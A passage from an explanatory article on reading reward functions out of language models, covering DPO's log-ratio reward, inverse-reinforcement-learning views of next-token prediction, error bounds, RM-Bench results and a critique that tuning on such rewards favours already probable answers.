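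They confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The log ratio identified correct routes in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, yet the same models never produced a correct route. The ratio can therefore contain information about responses that neither the starting model nor the tuned model is likely to write.

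### Reading a reward from one ordinary model

Some researchers look for a reward in a single language model, without a starting model for comparison. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) trained models using ordinary next-token prediction plus a term that links the values of successive tokens, then extracted rewards from the trained models.

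Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that no additional training is necessary. A language model computes a number called a *logit* for each possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities. Li and colleagues show that next-token prediction solves the same problem as a form of offline inverse reinforcement learning, with the logits as action values. The total reward of a response is then

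R(x,y) = α log π(y|x) + V(x)

where α is the temperature. This is the earlier formula with a uniform reference policy, apart from a constant for each token. Subtracting the starting model's log-probability from the tuned model's, as DPO's implicit reward does, removes what was already common in ordinary text.

The approach treats the people who wrote the training text as optimal agents, so a response gets a high reward if people often write such things. If a popular misconception is twice as probable as the correct answer, its reward is higher by α log 2. Longer responses also tend to score lower, because each additional token usually reduces the probability of the whole response.

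Li and colleagues acknowledge that even knowing the writers' behaviour perfectly would not determine their true reward. They instead bound the error in predicted preferences between two responses by αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in any log-probability. With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible error, at 200 tokens, so it guarantees nothing for longer responses.

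On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the method ranked 70.2% of pairs correctly. The best specially trained reward model in the comparison scored 70.1%, and the best approach that prompted the same language model for a judgement scored 64.6%. The method did best on safety (91.2%) and chat (84.7%), but scored only 56.7% on maths and 53.2% on code. The language model's developers had already tuned it to follow instructions, so the test doesn't isolate what next-token prediction contributes.

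They also used the reward to tune a maths model, which raised its average score on five tests from 33.0 to 38.8. They prove that the upper bound on the tuned model's shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the response, while the bound for the original model grows with the square of the length. But comparing upper bounds doesn't establish that the tuned model is better.

A simpler explanation for the gain is that tuning favours responses that were already probable. Maximising α times the expected log-probability of a response under the original model π, with a KL penalty of weight κ, gives a model proportional to π(y|x) raised to the power 1 + α/κ. With the experiment's κ of 0.01 and α = 1, the power is 101, so the optimal model almost always writes the original model's most probable response. This can improve maths scores if the most probable answers are already correct. In Li and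 colleagues' example, the original model drifted into nonsense and computer code, while the tuned model gave a short, clear solution.

The same calculation shows that when the most probable answer is wrong, tuning makes that mistake more frequent. Li and colleagues, who describe their results as initial, warn that the method could amplify a model's biases in this way. They suggest combining it with occasional feedback from people or fixed rules.
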